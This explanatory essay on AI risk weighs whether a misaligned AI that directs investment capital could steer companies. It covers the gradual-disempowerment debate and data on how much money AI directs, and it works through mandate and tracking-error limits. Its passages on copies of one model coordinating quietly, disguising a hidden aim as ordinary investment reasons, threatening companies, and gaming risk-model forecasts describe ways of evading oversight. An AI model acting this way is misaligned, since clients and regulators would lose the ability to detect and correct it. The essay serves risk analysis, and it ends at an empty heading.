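# Whether control of investment capital would give a misaligned AI power over companies

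## The claim, and how investment money reaches companies

Companies pay for new factories, research and takeovers partly from their own profits and partly with money from investors. Much of the investors' money ultimately belongs to households, which hold it through pension schemes, insurance policies and savings. Most households leave the choice of companies to an allocator, meaning whoever or whatever decides where a pool of investment money goes. An allocator can be a fund manager, a lending officer at a bank, or a computer program that does the work of either.

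AI systems have begun to take over parts of this work. Some writers on AI risk ask what would happen if such a system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its users and developers did not intend. Could it steer companies, or even the economy, through the money it directs? The argument that it could has four steps, and it fails if any one of them fails:

1. AI systems come to direct a large part of the world's investment capital.
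2. Directing capital gives an allocator influence over companies.
3. A misaligned AI can use that influence for aims other than its clients' returns.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

### Where the claim comes from

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, a program runs the business, and the owner is a venture capital fund (a fund that buys stakes in young companies) controlled by another algorithm. Each replacement makes sense as a way to raise profits. If this happens everywhere, algorithm-run banks end up lending to algorithm-run companies that sell to one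 another, and the economy grows without serving anybody.

Alexander considered the objection that humans put up the first money, so they should remain the "stockholders of last resort" however many funds own funds that own companies. Alexander guessed that if a hundred layers separate a raw-materials company from any person, and each layer departs slightly from what its neighbour wants, the hundredth may depart a great deal from what people want. Alexander did not expect this future, mainly because superintelligence seemed likely to arrive first and change everything. The essay also says that a non-human entity with its own preferences would be only as powerful as its share of the money, which weakens the worry about capital. On that view, an allocator with 1% of the capital has about 1% of the power, so anyone who fears a misaligned allocator with much less than half the world's money has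 to identify situations where a small share of capital gives disproportionate power.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) credits Alexander with the idea and tells a similar story, with more detail about the mechanism. In the story, companies adopt management software because those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other faster and faster, and in one version the banks also automate to keep up with the payments. Critch argues that competition drives the process regardless of which system takes each step, so correcting or switching off one AI system may not stop it.

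The best-known version of the claim is called gradual disempowerment. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small, steady improvements in AI can erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without an abrupt takeover, as machines replace human labour and thinking. The thinking that machines replace includes choosing investments. If AI does this better than people, managers who insist on human judgement lose clients to managers who don't, and decisions about capital gradually pass to machines through steps that are each sensible. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or coordinating with others.

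### Drift and deliberate use

Alexander, Critch and Kulveit's group all describe drift. This differs from a case where one AI system, or many copies of it with the same aim, deliberately uses the money it controls to benefit itself. For example, it might favour companies that will supply it with computing power, or withhold money from a company whose products could expose it.

Under drift, a company would do much the same thing whichever allocator held its shares, because all allocators respond to the same competitive pressure. Removing one of them would therefore change little. Removing the allocator is a remedy for deliberate use, because in that case the company's behavior depends on which allocator holds its shares. Evidence about what a single large investor can make a company do is therefore relevant to deliberate use but has little bearing on drift.

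The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual reasoning for why an AI system might want capital. Money helps with almost any goal, so systems that pursue goals may well seek it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), however, Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, and stresses that it takes a separate argument to show that powerful AI would leave humans powerless. The claim about capital needs a similar argument between its first two steps, because an AI that directs money may not be able to influence companies with it.

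Clients may also be unable to tell reliably what goals an AI allocator is pursuing. Machine learning tends to leave a system's goals opaque, so although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing" (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). A record of good returns does not rule out a second aim, because a system with one would also have every reason to earn good returns.

How far such a system would go depends on what its other aim costs it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models this trade-off. The owner of a firm hands an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent puts part of it, b, into an unauthorised task and the rest into the owner's business, and chooses b to maximise

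m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is what the agent gains from the unauthorised task. The term m(X) is the fraction of profit that the owner expects to keep, given the chance of a disaster that hits all firms at once. That chance rises with X, the total diversion by all agents. The agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to f as it takes away from expected profit.

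In this model, market prices discourage agents from diverting AI work. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more, so agents give up more by diverting it. The risk of disaster encourages diversion, because it lowers the reward for useful work without changing f. The economy can then settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion, but this is weak evidence because the values are guesses.

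Pinter's agents divide computing capacity inside a firm rather than clients' money between firms, so the results do not carry over directly to investment, but the structure does. The owner keeps formal authority but cannot reverse an allocation that the agent has already carried out, and the agent cares enough about profit that misbehaving means losing something it values. For an investor, the corresponding quantity is slack, meaning the return an allocator can give up for another aim without breaking its clients' rules or losing their business. Pinter also finds that more concentrated control is not automatically worse. When a single controller directs the agents of many firms, diversion can go up or down, because the controller takes account of losses that separate agents ignore.

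### The reply that humans would still own the capital

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the work of Kulveit's group, Tom Davidson found the economic part unconvincing. Davidson grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital and earn a great deal of income from it. Superhuman AI can invest that income for them, "absent sabotage from misaligned AI". Davidson also sees no reason why competition would push anyone to give up ownership, since owners can compete by letting AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight. The outcome would be extreme concentration of wealth among humans, which is bad in its own way but leaves some humans in charge.

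Kulveit answered in the comments that this amounts to trusting in index funds (funds that hold a slice of every company on a published list) and in taxes on AI. An economy in technological upheaval is hard to index, and property rights hold only while a state enforces them. Officials can also collect income in a person's name while that person has little say in its use. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects in the name of the king, who once decided how to spend the money. Davidson replied that people would not have to rely on index funds alone, because AI systems would invest for them as venture capitalists do now, and it would take "fairly egregious misalignment" for that to fail. One commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, objected that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their adviser. Another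 participant pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they give them no advantage.

Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about ownership, since none of the replies explains how humans would lose ownership of the capital. However, the exception Davidson allows is exactly the case of a misaligned allocator. Such a system can direct capital it doesn't own if its clients let it choose the investments, and clients who give up all oversight in order to compete are the least likely to notice that it is misaligned. An essay on inequality that Alexander discusses in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes a similar assumption, that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers and will therefore earn the same return. That conclusion also requires the advisers to be equally loyal.

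Kulveit cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a post by the blogger Beren, on the trouble with indexing. The post also makes two other arguments about whether capital gives influence at all. The first is that new companies in fast-growing sectors often need little outside money. Many internet start-ups grew large on small investments, and their founders kept control. The second is that owners have limited power over the companies they own. Managers know the business from inside, give it their full attention and hold most of the legal authority to run it, while an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses.

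Beren offers this as a reason why human owners would lose control of companies that AI systems run. The same reasoning applies equally to a misaligned AI whose only influence over a company comes from the capital it invests. A superhuman allocator might narrow the knowledge gap, since it could follow thousands of companies closely at once, but knowing more about a company does not give an investor the authority to run it.

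### From a saver to a company

Investors hold claims on companies in a few standard forms. A share is part ownership of a company. It usually carries a vote at shareholders' meetings and a claim on any profit the company pays out, and the company never has to repay the purchase price. A bond is a tradable promise to pay interest and repay a fixed sum on a set date. A loan is a similar promise, but a bank or fund negotiates it directly with the company and often holds it until it is due. A fund pools money from many clients, and its manager, normally a specialist firm, invests it for them.

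Suppose a hospital and one of its nurses together pay $500 a month into a pension scheme. The scheme's trustees, who are legally responsible for the money, hire a manager and write a mandate, which limits how the manager may invest it. The scheme is the client and the manager is the allocator. The nurse is neither, and probably doesn't know who the manager is. One month's money might be divided as follows (the proportions are invented).

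| Part of the $500 | What the manager does with it | Who receives the cash |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | Buys existing shares on a stock exchange | The investor who sells them |
| $100 | Buys existing bonds | The investor who sells them |
| $50 | Buys bonds that an electricity company is issuing | The electricity company |
| $50 | Lends to a maker of machine tools | The machine-tool maker |

Only $100 of the $500 reaches a company as new money, through the primary market, where companies raise money from investors. The other $400 changes hands in the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares and bonds among themselves and the companies that issued them receive nothing. When people talk about investors "putting money into" a large listed company, they mostly mean purchases in the secondary market.

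The $300 of shares can still matter to the companies, because heavy buying or selling may move the share price and the manager often casts the votes attached to the shares. But an allocator can deny a company cash only when the company is trying to raise it, and a profitable company may go for years without doing so.

An AI system could enter this chain by advising the trustees, picking the shares, casting the votes or approving the loan. In each case somebody has the formal power to overrule it. The trustees can dismiss the manager, the manager can override or replace the software, and the company can turn an offer down. But they have to notice a problem before they can respond to it, and the people closest to the nurse in the chain mostly see a quarterly return and a list of holdings.

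### What counts as influence

Bales uses political theorists' standard notion of power over others, taken from Robert Dahl's 1957 work. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. Similarly, an allocator influences a company when the company takes a decision it would not otherwise have taken, because of what the allocator did or threatened. Influence is narrower than power in Bales's sense, because it requires a changed decision, while Bales also counts an unused ability as power. Researchers can look for changed decisions in the records of real companies.

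Two questions test for it. Would the company have decided otherwise without this allocator? And could another investor have taken its place?

Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million at 6% a year to build a new plant, and an allocator refuses to lend because it does not want the plant to exist. If other investors will lend at 6.1%, the refusal costs the company $100,000 a year and the plant goes ahead. If the next-best offer is 9%, the extra cost is $3 million a year, and the directors may well drop the plan. If the company has to repay an old debt on Friday and nobody else can study its accounts by then, the allocator can ask for almost anything. The loan is the same size in all three cases, but the price of a substitute and the time it takes to find one differ.

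Under the two questions, an allocator does not influence a company by voting for a merger that would have passed anyway, or by demanding cost cuts that every other shareholder is demanding too. Cheating its clients, however badly, doesn't count either if the companies it invests in carry on as before. A threat counts if it works, even though no money moves and outsiders may never hear of it, so this form of influence is hard to measure.

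Whether a rejected borrower can get money elsewhere depends on who the other investors are. Ten funds with ten human managers give it ten separate chances, but it may have only one if the same AI model makes the decisions for all ten funds.

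## How much money AI systems direct, and when separate funds act as one

Funds that share a model can leave a borrower without alternatives only if the model makes the decisions. Most investment firms now use AI somewhere, but a firm whose analysts summarise company reports with a chatbot has given AI much less control than one whose software picks the shares.

### Four degrees of delegation

The manager who invests the nurse's pension money might use AI only to read filings and news and summarise them for an analyst. A misaligned system could leave out a lawsuit or dwell on a rival's bad quarter. That may tip a close decision, but the analyst has other sources and can ignore the summary.

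If an AI recommends trades and a person approves them, the AI decides which options the person sees. Someone who has to review two hundred recommendations a week will probably reject few of them. A misaligned AI could recommend a company it favours whenever two choices look equally good, though the person would still question a strange recommendation.

The manager might also let AI trade within rules that people set. For example, a person might decide to buy $50 million of a company's shares and let a program decide when to buy and in what amounts. Systematic funds go further. People write a formula for ranking shares, and a program buys whatever ranks highest. A misaligned program could waste money or reveal the client's plans to other traders, but it would have little influence over which companies the client owns.

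Finally, an AI can decide alone which companies to own, how much of each to hold and when to sell, while people check only that it stays within the mandate. Such a system could hold a favoured company for years, or avoid that company's competitor, and give an ordinary investment reason each time. It may still not control how the shares are voted, because many investment managers leave voting to separate staff.

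### How much money follows AI's choices

Asset managers commonly use AI for research. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers and found that 55% had AI in the investment process of at least one strategy, but they made little use of it in portfolio construction or trade execution, according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026). *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, found that 53% of 323 institutions used AI or aimed to within a year, mainly to analyse data.

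Few firms give AI systems much autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The survey relied on self-reports from only about 100 firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

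ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, received 728 responses to a similar survey. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI, of which 34 (4%) were in portfolio optimisation (19), algorithmic trading (10), high-frequency trading (3) or automated advice (2). Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. The sample is lopsided, since Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses and Luxembourg, the EU's largest fund centre, supplied five.

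These surveys count firms and uses of AI, but the best source on money is an earlier study by the same regulator. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds and found 145 funds that said they used AI or machine learning to invest. Of these, 106 were still on the market in early 2024, and they held just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the money in the EU's main type of regulated fund. AI was the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the 145, and those funds held 5% of the assets, or roughly €650 million. Clients had mostly withdrawn money from AI funds over the previous three years, and the funds had performed neither better nor worse than others. The search missed managers who use AI without advertising it, but ESMA expects that in most such cases AI helps with intermediate steps and people still make the decisions.

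The best-known fund built around AI is Numerai, in San Francisco. It managed more than $900 million in December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. Numerai runs a tournament in which outsiders submit market predictions, and external AI agents can now do the research, build a model and enter it without a person. AI also improves the fund's risk models and helps construct its portfolio. Numerai's staff design the process, so it is debatable whether AI chooses the holdings alone, and counting all of the fund's money as AI-directed is a generous estimate. The fund plans to close to new investors at $1 billion, so new clients' money can't sustain its 67% growth for long.

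Smart Wealth, a Swiss manager, may be a purer case. Its AI agents forecast prices and build the portfolio without anyone intervening at the point of decision, according to Angelo Calvello, an unpaid adviser to the firm, in Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used*. Calvello adds that most managers who claim to use AI agents use them to run their offices more efficiently. Other funds are tiny. Aethon, which uses AI to generate trading signals, started with $50 million (Knab 2026, *Aethon Fund launches with $50 million*). The count should exclude funds such as Situational Awareness, where people make the decisions with heavy use of AI.

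Systematic hedge funds are much larger. Jupiter's systematic share business manages $30 billion, and another manager, Xantium, expects to start with a record $9 billion in early 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*. The only figure for the whole group is from 2017. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in slides for *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, cite an estimate that algorithm-based funds then controlled more than 30% of hedge-fund assets. If the share is still 30% and hedge funds now hold about $5 trillion, systematic funds have about $1.5 trillion.

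The table divides each amount by $150 trillion, an assumed round figure for the value of the world's listed shares. Some of these funds also hold bonds and other assets, so the percentages are somewhat too high.

| Pool of money | Assets | Share of $150 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Numerai | $0.9 billion | 0.0006% |
| EU funds with AI as the main driver (early 2024) | about $0.7 billion | 0.0005% |
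| All EU funds that disclose using AI (early 2024) | about $14 billion | 0.009% |
| Jupiter's systematic share business | $30 billion | 0.02% |
| All systematic hedge funds (rough guess) | $1.5 trillion | 1% |

Only the first two rows come close to AI that chooses holdings alone. Together they hold about $1.6 billion, and

$1.6 billion ÷ $150 trillion ≈ 0.001%,

or about one dollar in every 94,000. If funds missing from the count held a hundred times as much, the share would still be only about 0.1%. The 1% for systematic hedge funds is a loose upper figure for what AI might direct inside them, because many of their programs follow formulas that people wrote.

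So the first step of the argument, that AI systems come to direct a large part of the world's capital, is a forecast. The share they direct is small now, but it could grow quickly. A manager that already uses AI to recommend trades can let it make them by changing an internal rule, without any client moving money. If a few of the largest managers did this, the share could go from a thousandth of a percent to several percent in a year.

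### Counting by model

Counting fund by fund may understate how much money one model controls. Suppose 40 funds each hold $50 billion in shares, or 0.03% of the world's listed shares. If 30 of them use the same model, it advises on $1.5 trillion, or 1%. The model controls only the part of this money that would be invested elsewhere if its preferences changed. If its recommendations determine a fifth of each fund's holdings, it controls $300 billion, or 0.2%, which is six times what any single fund holds.

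Nobody has measured this share for a real model, but firms depend on a small number of suppliers. In ESMA's 2026 survey, 81% of generative AI uses relied on commercial models, and firms most often named Microsoft (47%) and OpenAI (20%) as their top provider. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

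Funds that share a supplier may still use different models, since Microsoft, for example, rents out models from several developers. Two funds can also use the same model with different instructions and data. Almost half of the generative AI uses in ESMA's survey let the model look up additional documents, and in 15% the firm had trained the model further. Hedge funds also have a commercial reason to differ from each other. Dan Morillo, who once ran share-trading research at Citadel, said that AI gives you the consensus, while profits come from the differences. A pension adviser or a retail investing app has much less reason to differ, because its clients are content with an ordinary return.

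The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has also examined what might happen to market stability when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A review, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), explains that markets can produce sensible prices from individually naive traders if their mistakes are independent and cancel out, but agents that run the same model may all make the same mistake at once.

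### What language models prefer to buy

Whether models do lean the same way is something researchers can test. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six language models invented evidence about 427 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each company, a separate model wrote equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell, each predicting a 5% price move. With the evidence balanced, any consistent answer had to come from the model. Each model decided ten times per company, with the evidence in random order, and the researchers calculated a score:

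preference = |buy decisions − sell decisions| ÷ 10

A score of 0 means five decisions each way, and a score of 1 means the same decision every time. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, so its decisions nearly always leaned strongly one way. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48, or about seven decisions one way and three the other. The highest-scoring industry also differed between models, with technology highest for DeepSeek-V3 and utilities for Qwen3.

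The paper reports a common preference for large companies because four of the six models scored significantly higher on them. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. But the score ignores direction, so a model that always sold large companies would score the same as one that always bought them. The finding supports only the weaker claim that models are more consistent in buying or selling companies that appear more often in their training data.

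A second test did record which way the models leaned. The researchers presented opposing arguments for buying recent winners and buying recent losers. All six models chose losers more often, and the gap was statistically significant for four of them. For GPT-4.1 it was 40 percentage points. This is the paper's best evidence that models from different developers would move money the same way.

These preferences were also hard to shift. Models nearly always changed their decision when all the evidence contradicted their preference, but often didn't when even a little evidence supported it. In the test of winners and losers, most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time, even though the opposing evidence predicted a 15% move and the supporting evidence only 5%. Lee and colleagues warn that the design is poorly suited to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering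 and can simply compare the numbers. Funds that choose a model in late 2026 would mostly pick reasoning models, so these effect sizes may be out of date.

Other experiments suggest different reasons why models might agree. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), seven models asked for investment advice kept favouring particular products, such as Apple shares. *Fin-Bias* (2026) reports that models reading a long analyst report tend to adopt the analyst's rating, even when the researchers made it up. Funds using different models could therefore make similar investments if their models read the same analysts' reports, and anyone who can influence those analysts could influence all of those funds.

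Models also follow each other. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 models made recommendations alone or after seeing what others had recommended. All 13 moved away from their independent judgement, on average further than people had in an experiment on choosing songs. Models that don't reason before answering moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as reasoning models. The experiment shows a tendency but doesn't measure how strong it would be in a fund, because the task was not investment, where a model that follows others may pay too much.

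### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Separate systems can also end up acting together without sharing a model or seeing each other's decisions. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) show this in a simulated market. In each round, a few traders buy and sell an asset that expires when the round ends, and each knows what it will be worth. Other orders come from a "noise" trader, who buys and sells at random, and from investors who ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker (a dealer who takes the other side of trades) sets the price.

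A trader who orders x units of an asset worth v at price p earns (v − p) · x. Large orders push the price toward v and shrink every trader's profit. Suppose the asset is worth d more than its average and each unit ordered raises the price by λ. With N traders, a trader who competes orders d ÷ ((N + 1)λ), while a member of a cartel that maximises joint profit orders d ÷ (2Nλ). With two traders, these orders are d ÷ (3λ) and d ÷ (4λ), so each cartel member trades a quarter less than a competing trader and earns an eighth more. Either member could earn even more for one round by ordering extra at the other's expense, so cartels usually need a way to punish cheating.

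Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with algorithms that learn by trial and error. Each keeps a table of scores, Q, that estimate how much profit an order x brings in over time when the market is in state s. The state consists of the last round's price and value and the current value. After each round the algorithm updates one score:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, x) + α · (profit + ρ · best Q in the next state)

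Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually picks the order with the highest score but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time.

Across a wide range of settings, the algorithms ended up earning more than traders competing with each other would. When random trading is light and many investors ignore the news, the last price shows whether a trader was aggressive. The algorithms learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. This pattern punishes cheating, although nobody designed it to.

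When random trading is heavy, prices reveal too little for that, and the algorithms become cautious through a learning error. If an aggressive order loses heavily through bad luck, its score drops and the algorithm stops trying it, so the score is never corrected. After good luck, the algorithm repeats the order until later results correct the score. All the algorithms end up too cautious, and all of them profit. Adding more traders weakens both effects.

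Dou and colleagues call both patterns collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there is none. The objection to the word is fair, especially for the learning error, where nothing punishes a trader who departs from the pattern. Whatever the behaviour is called, it makes prices less accurate and trading harder for other investors.

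The simulation has narrower implications for control over companies than its title suggests. Its algorithms are simple score tables in an artificial market, and the asset they trade has no company behind it to vote on or lend to. The algorithms also aren't misaligned, since each does what its owner wants by making money, at outsiders' expense. Still, the simulation shows that dividing money among separate systems doesn't guarantee that they will compete.

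How quickly and reliably algorithms learn this also matters. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied two algorithms that set prices for competing products. They could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they learned punishments strong enough to make cheating for one round unprofitable. Completing 50,000 rounds takes 14 hours for an algorithm that acts every second, but about 200 years for one that acts once per trading day. High-speed traders could therefore learn to hold back in a live market, but decisions about which companies to own are too infrequent for algorithms to learn this way. Training in a simulated market would be faster, though what the algorithms learned would depend on how well the simulation imitated their rivals.

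### A shared bias and a shared aim

All of these experiments involve either shared preferences or the ordinary pursuit of profit. A shared bias moves money in one direction whatever the company does. If a model advises on $1.5 trillion and its bias puts an extra 1% of that into Apple, demand for Apple's shares rises by $15 billion. A bias can still change companies' decisions if they discover what it favors and adapt, for instance by rewriting their reports. But nobody is choosing the result, and the bias may work against a misaligned system's goals.

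With a shared aim, the money would depend on what the company did. Copies of a model in many funds would buy a company's shares or bonds because it was helping them, and sell or refuse to lend when it stopped. This would require much more than a common preference:

1. The aim has to be the same in every copy, although funds give the copies different instructions and data and sometimes train them further.
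2. Each copy has to recognise which company decisions matter to the aim, using what it can see from inside one fund.
3. The copies have to act at about the same time. They might manage this without messages if each expects the others to see the same public news and reach the same conclusion, but each would also need some idea of how much money the others control.
4. Every copy has to keep the cost to its own fund small and give a believable investment reason, while the combined trades are large enough to matter.
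5. To make a threat, the copies have to let the company know what they want without alerting anyone else.

A single system managing all the money would avoid the third problem and could handle the fourth by planning centrally. Separate funds that use the same model are therefore less dangerous than one system managing the same amount, unless the copies of the model can communicate or predict each other well.

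An experiment could distinguish a model that invests to further some aim from one with a general bias, such as a preference for technology companies. Researchers would show the model pairs of companies with the same financial prospects, where only one is about to do something that would help or hurt the suspected aim. A general bias would affect both companies equally, while a model pursuing the aim would favour one of them. The model would have to believe that other copies were making the same choice for other funds, because a copy that expected to act alone might see no point in giving up any return.

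## How far mandates and benchmarks let an allocator stray

A misaligned AI managing a fund can favour a company only within the fund's rules, which mostly limit what the fund can hold, and only while its clients keep it on. Clients mostly judge the fund by its returns, so the AI has to keep those high enough to avoid scrutiny.

Most mandates are confidential, but Norway publishes the limits on its Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue and is worth about $2 trillion. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money for the finance ministry.

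### What a fund may own, and how much of it

A mandate first sets which assets an allocator may hold. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management*, Norway's fund has to keep 60–80% of its money in shares and 20–40% in bonds, with at most 7% in unlisted property. The bank also has to approve every instrument and market. Under rules like these, an allocator might have no permitted way to finance a private computing company.

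In the United States, a fund whose name suggests a kind of investment, such as large growing companies, must have a policy of keeping at least 80% of its assets in that kind. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *SEC Staff Publishes Additional Names Rule FAQs, SEC Proposes N-PORT Amendments* (2026), regulators will let funds make some of these policies stricter without the usual 60 days' notice to shareholders. An AI that wanted to loosen one would still have to give that notice.

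The U.S. Code sets position limits for diversified funds. At least 75% of such a fund's total assets must consist of cash, government securities, other funds' securities, and other holdings limited, for any one issuer, to 5% of the fund's total assets and 10% of the issuer's votes.

If a $100 billion fund can put at most 5% of its assets in one company, it can invest up to $5 billion there. If each share has one vote, that buys 10% of the votes in a company worth $50 billion. A fund that is also limited to 10% of a company's votes would reach the 5% limit first in larger companies and the limit on votes first in smaller ones.

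Neither of the rule's limits applies to the other 25% of assets, so the fund could put $25 billion into one company and still count as diversified. It also keeps that status if a rising price pushes a holding past 5%. A fund can also choose to be non-diversified, in which case the rule doesn't apply. The limits apply to each fund separately, so ten funds that follow the same AI could each invest up to the full limits.

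A tax rule applies the same 5% and 10% thresholds to half of a fund's assets, and in practice it restricts funds more. *The Hidden Cost of Stock Market Concentration* (Pastor, Sikorskaya and Wang, 2026) found that in late 2024, 171 US share funds with almost $1.4 trillion in total were within five percentage points of breaking this rule. Funds near the limit trimmed their largest holdings and bought smaller companies. The rule affects them because a few giant companies now make up so much of their benchmarks. It does little to stop a fund from making a large bet on a medium-sized company.

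Since 2019, the SEC has let an index fund become non-diversified without a shareholder vote if companies in its index grow too large, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Issues No-Action Relief for Diversified Index Funds, ETFs* (2019). This relief doesn't help an allocator that wants to depart from the index.

### Tracking error

A fund can obey every position limit and still look nothing like its benchmark, so many clients limit tracking error as well. The calculation starts from active weights. A stock's active weight, a, is its share of the fund, w, minus its share of the benchmark, b:

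aᵢ = wᵢ − bᵢ

If a company makes up 1% of the benchmark and 3% of the fund, its active weight is 2 percentage points. Active weights add up to zero, because every extra dollar in one stock comes out of others. The fund beats its benchmark by the sum of each active weight times that stock's return, and tracking error is the standard deviation of this sum over a year:

tracking error = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ σᵢⱼ)

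Here σᵢⱼ is the covariance between the returns of stocks i and j, which is high when two volatile stocks tend to move together.

Suppose a $100 billion fund with a 2% limit copies its benchmark except for one bet. It moves a fraction x of its money out of the benchmark portfolio and into a single stock. Tracking error is then x times the volatility of the stock's return relative to the benchmark. If that volatility is 30% a year,

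x · 30% = 2%, so x ≈ 6.7%

The allocator can bet $6.7 billion on one company, which buys 3.3% of a company worth $200 billion. A diversified US fund would have to count that bet toward the 25% of its assets that are exempt from the 5% limit on holdings in any one company.

The fund has much less room to punish the same company, because it can buy about twenty times as much of the company's stock as it can sell. If the benchmark's companies are together worth $60 trillion, this one makes up 0.33% of the benchmark, and the fund holds about $330 million of its shares. Selling them all adds only 0.1% of tracking error, but the fund then has nothing left to sell unless its mandate lets it bet on falling prices.

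If the fund spreads its money over several companies, it can bet more in total but less on each. With n equal bets whose relative returns are independent, each can be 6.7% ÷ √n of the fund. With 25 companies worth $200 billion each, the fund can bet $1.3 billion on each, or 0.7% of the company's shares, and $33 billion in total.

An allocator can make a larger bet on one company if it funds the purchase by selling similar companies. If it sells others in the same industry, and the chosen company's return relative to theirs has a volatility of only 20%, the bet can grow to 10% of the fund, provided the fund already had that much invested in the industry. This would suit an AI that wanted to help one company against its competitors.

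All these figures assume that the fund takes no other risks, but an allocator trying to beat its benchmark also needs tracking error for its ordinary investments. The squares of independent tracking errors add up, so if the ordinary investments have a tracking error of 1.5%, that leaves √(2² − 1.5²) ≈ 1.3% for the favoured stock, and the bet shrinks to 4.4% of the fund.

A 2% limit on tracking error is fairly tight for a fund that picks stocks. *Benchmarking Intensity* (Pavlova and Sikorskaya, 2022) found that the average tracking error of such funds in the United States fell from 7% in the early 2000s to below 4% in the 2010s. A 4% limit would allow a single bet twice as large as a 2% limit would.

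Norway's fund has a tracking-error limit of 1.25% and was using only 0.4% at the end of 2025. For a fund of that size, the cap on votes matters more. A bet on one company that used the whole tracking-error limit would come to about $83 billion, or 42% of a $200 billion company, but the mandate allows the fund at most 10% of a listed company's votes, except in real estate companies. The fund's largest stake under that cap was already 9.7%.

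Clients can also change the limit. Norway cut its limit from 1.5 percentage points to 1 after the financial crisis. The fund's manager, Norges Bank, later asked for 2 percentage points in its *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, but the limit has stood at 1.25 since 2016, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

### Checks before a trade and reviews after it

Fund managers normally use software that checks each order against the fund's limits before the order reaches the market. It can stop an AI from buying too much of a company, or anything on a prohibited list, as long as the AI can't alter the software or its data. But the software doesn't check why an order was placed, so any order within the limits goes through.

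Tracking-error checks also depend on a forecast. Norges Bank's model estimates future volatility from past prices, and an AI that understood such a model could pick stocks whose risk it underestimates. The bank accepts that no single measure captures all the risks, so it also runs stress tests and requires the share portfolio to overlap with the benchmark by at least 60%. The actual overlap was 87%. An overlap rule is harder to game because it compares holdings without a forecast.

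Clients later compare the fund's results with its benchmark, partly because they can't easily specify the right holdings in advance. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues model this in *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management* by assuming that a contract can't dictate the manager's portfolio.

Large clients often replace managers, and not only because of losses. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had ended 227 of the 308 share mandates it had given to outside managers since 1998, according to Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *This Sovereign Wealth Fund Terminates an Average of 11 Fund Mandates* (2020). Measured by assets, the most common reason was a change in the fund's own strategy. Norges Bank also limits each outside manager to 0.5% of the fund, or about $10 billion, so a misaligned manager could direct only a small part of it.

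### How benchmarks shape holdings and corporate investment

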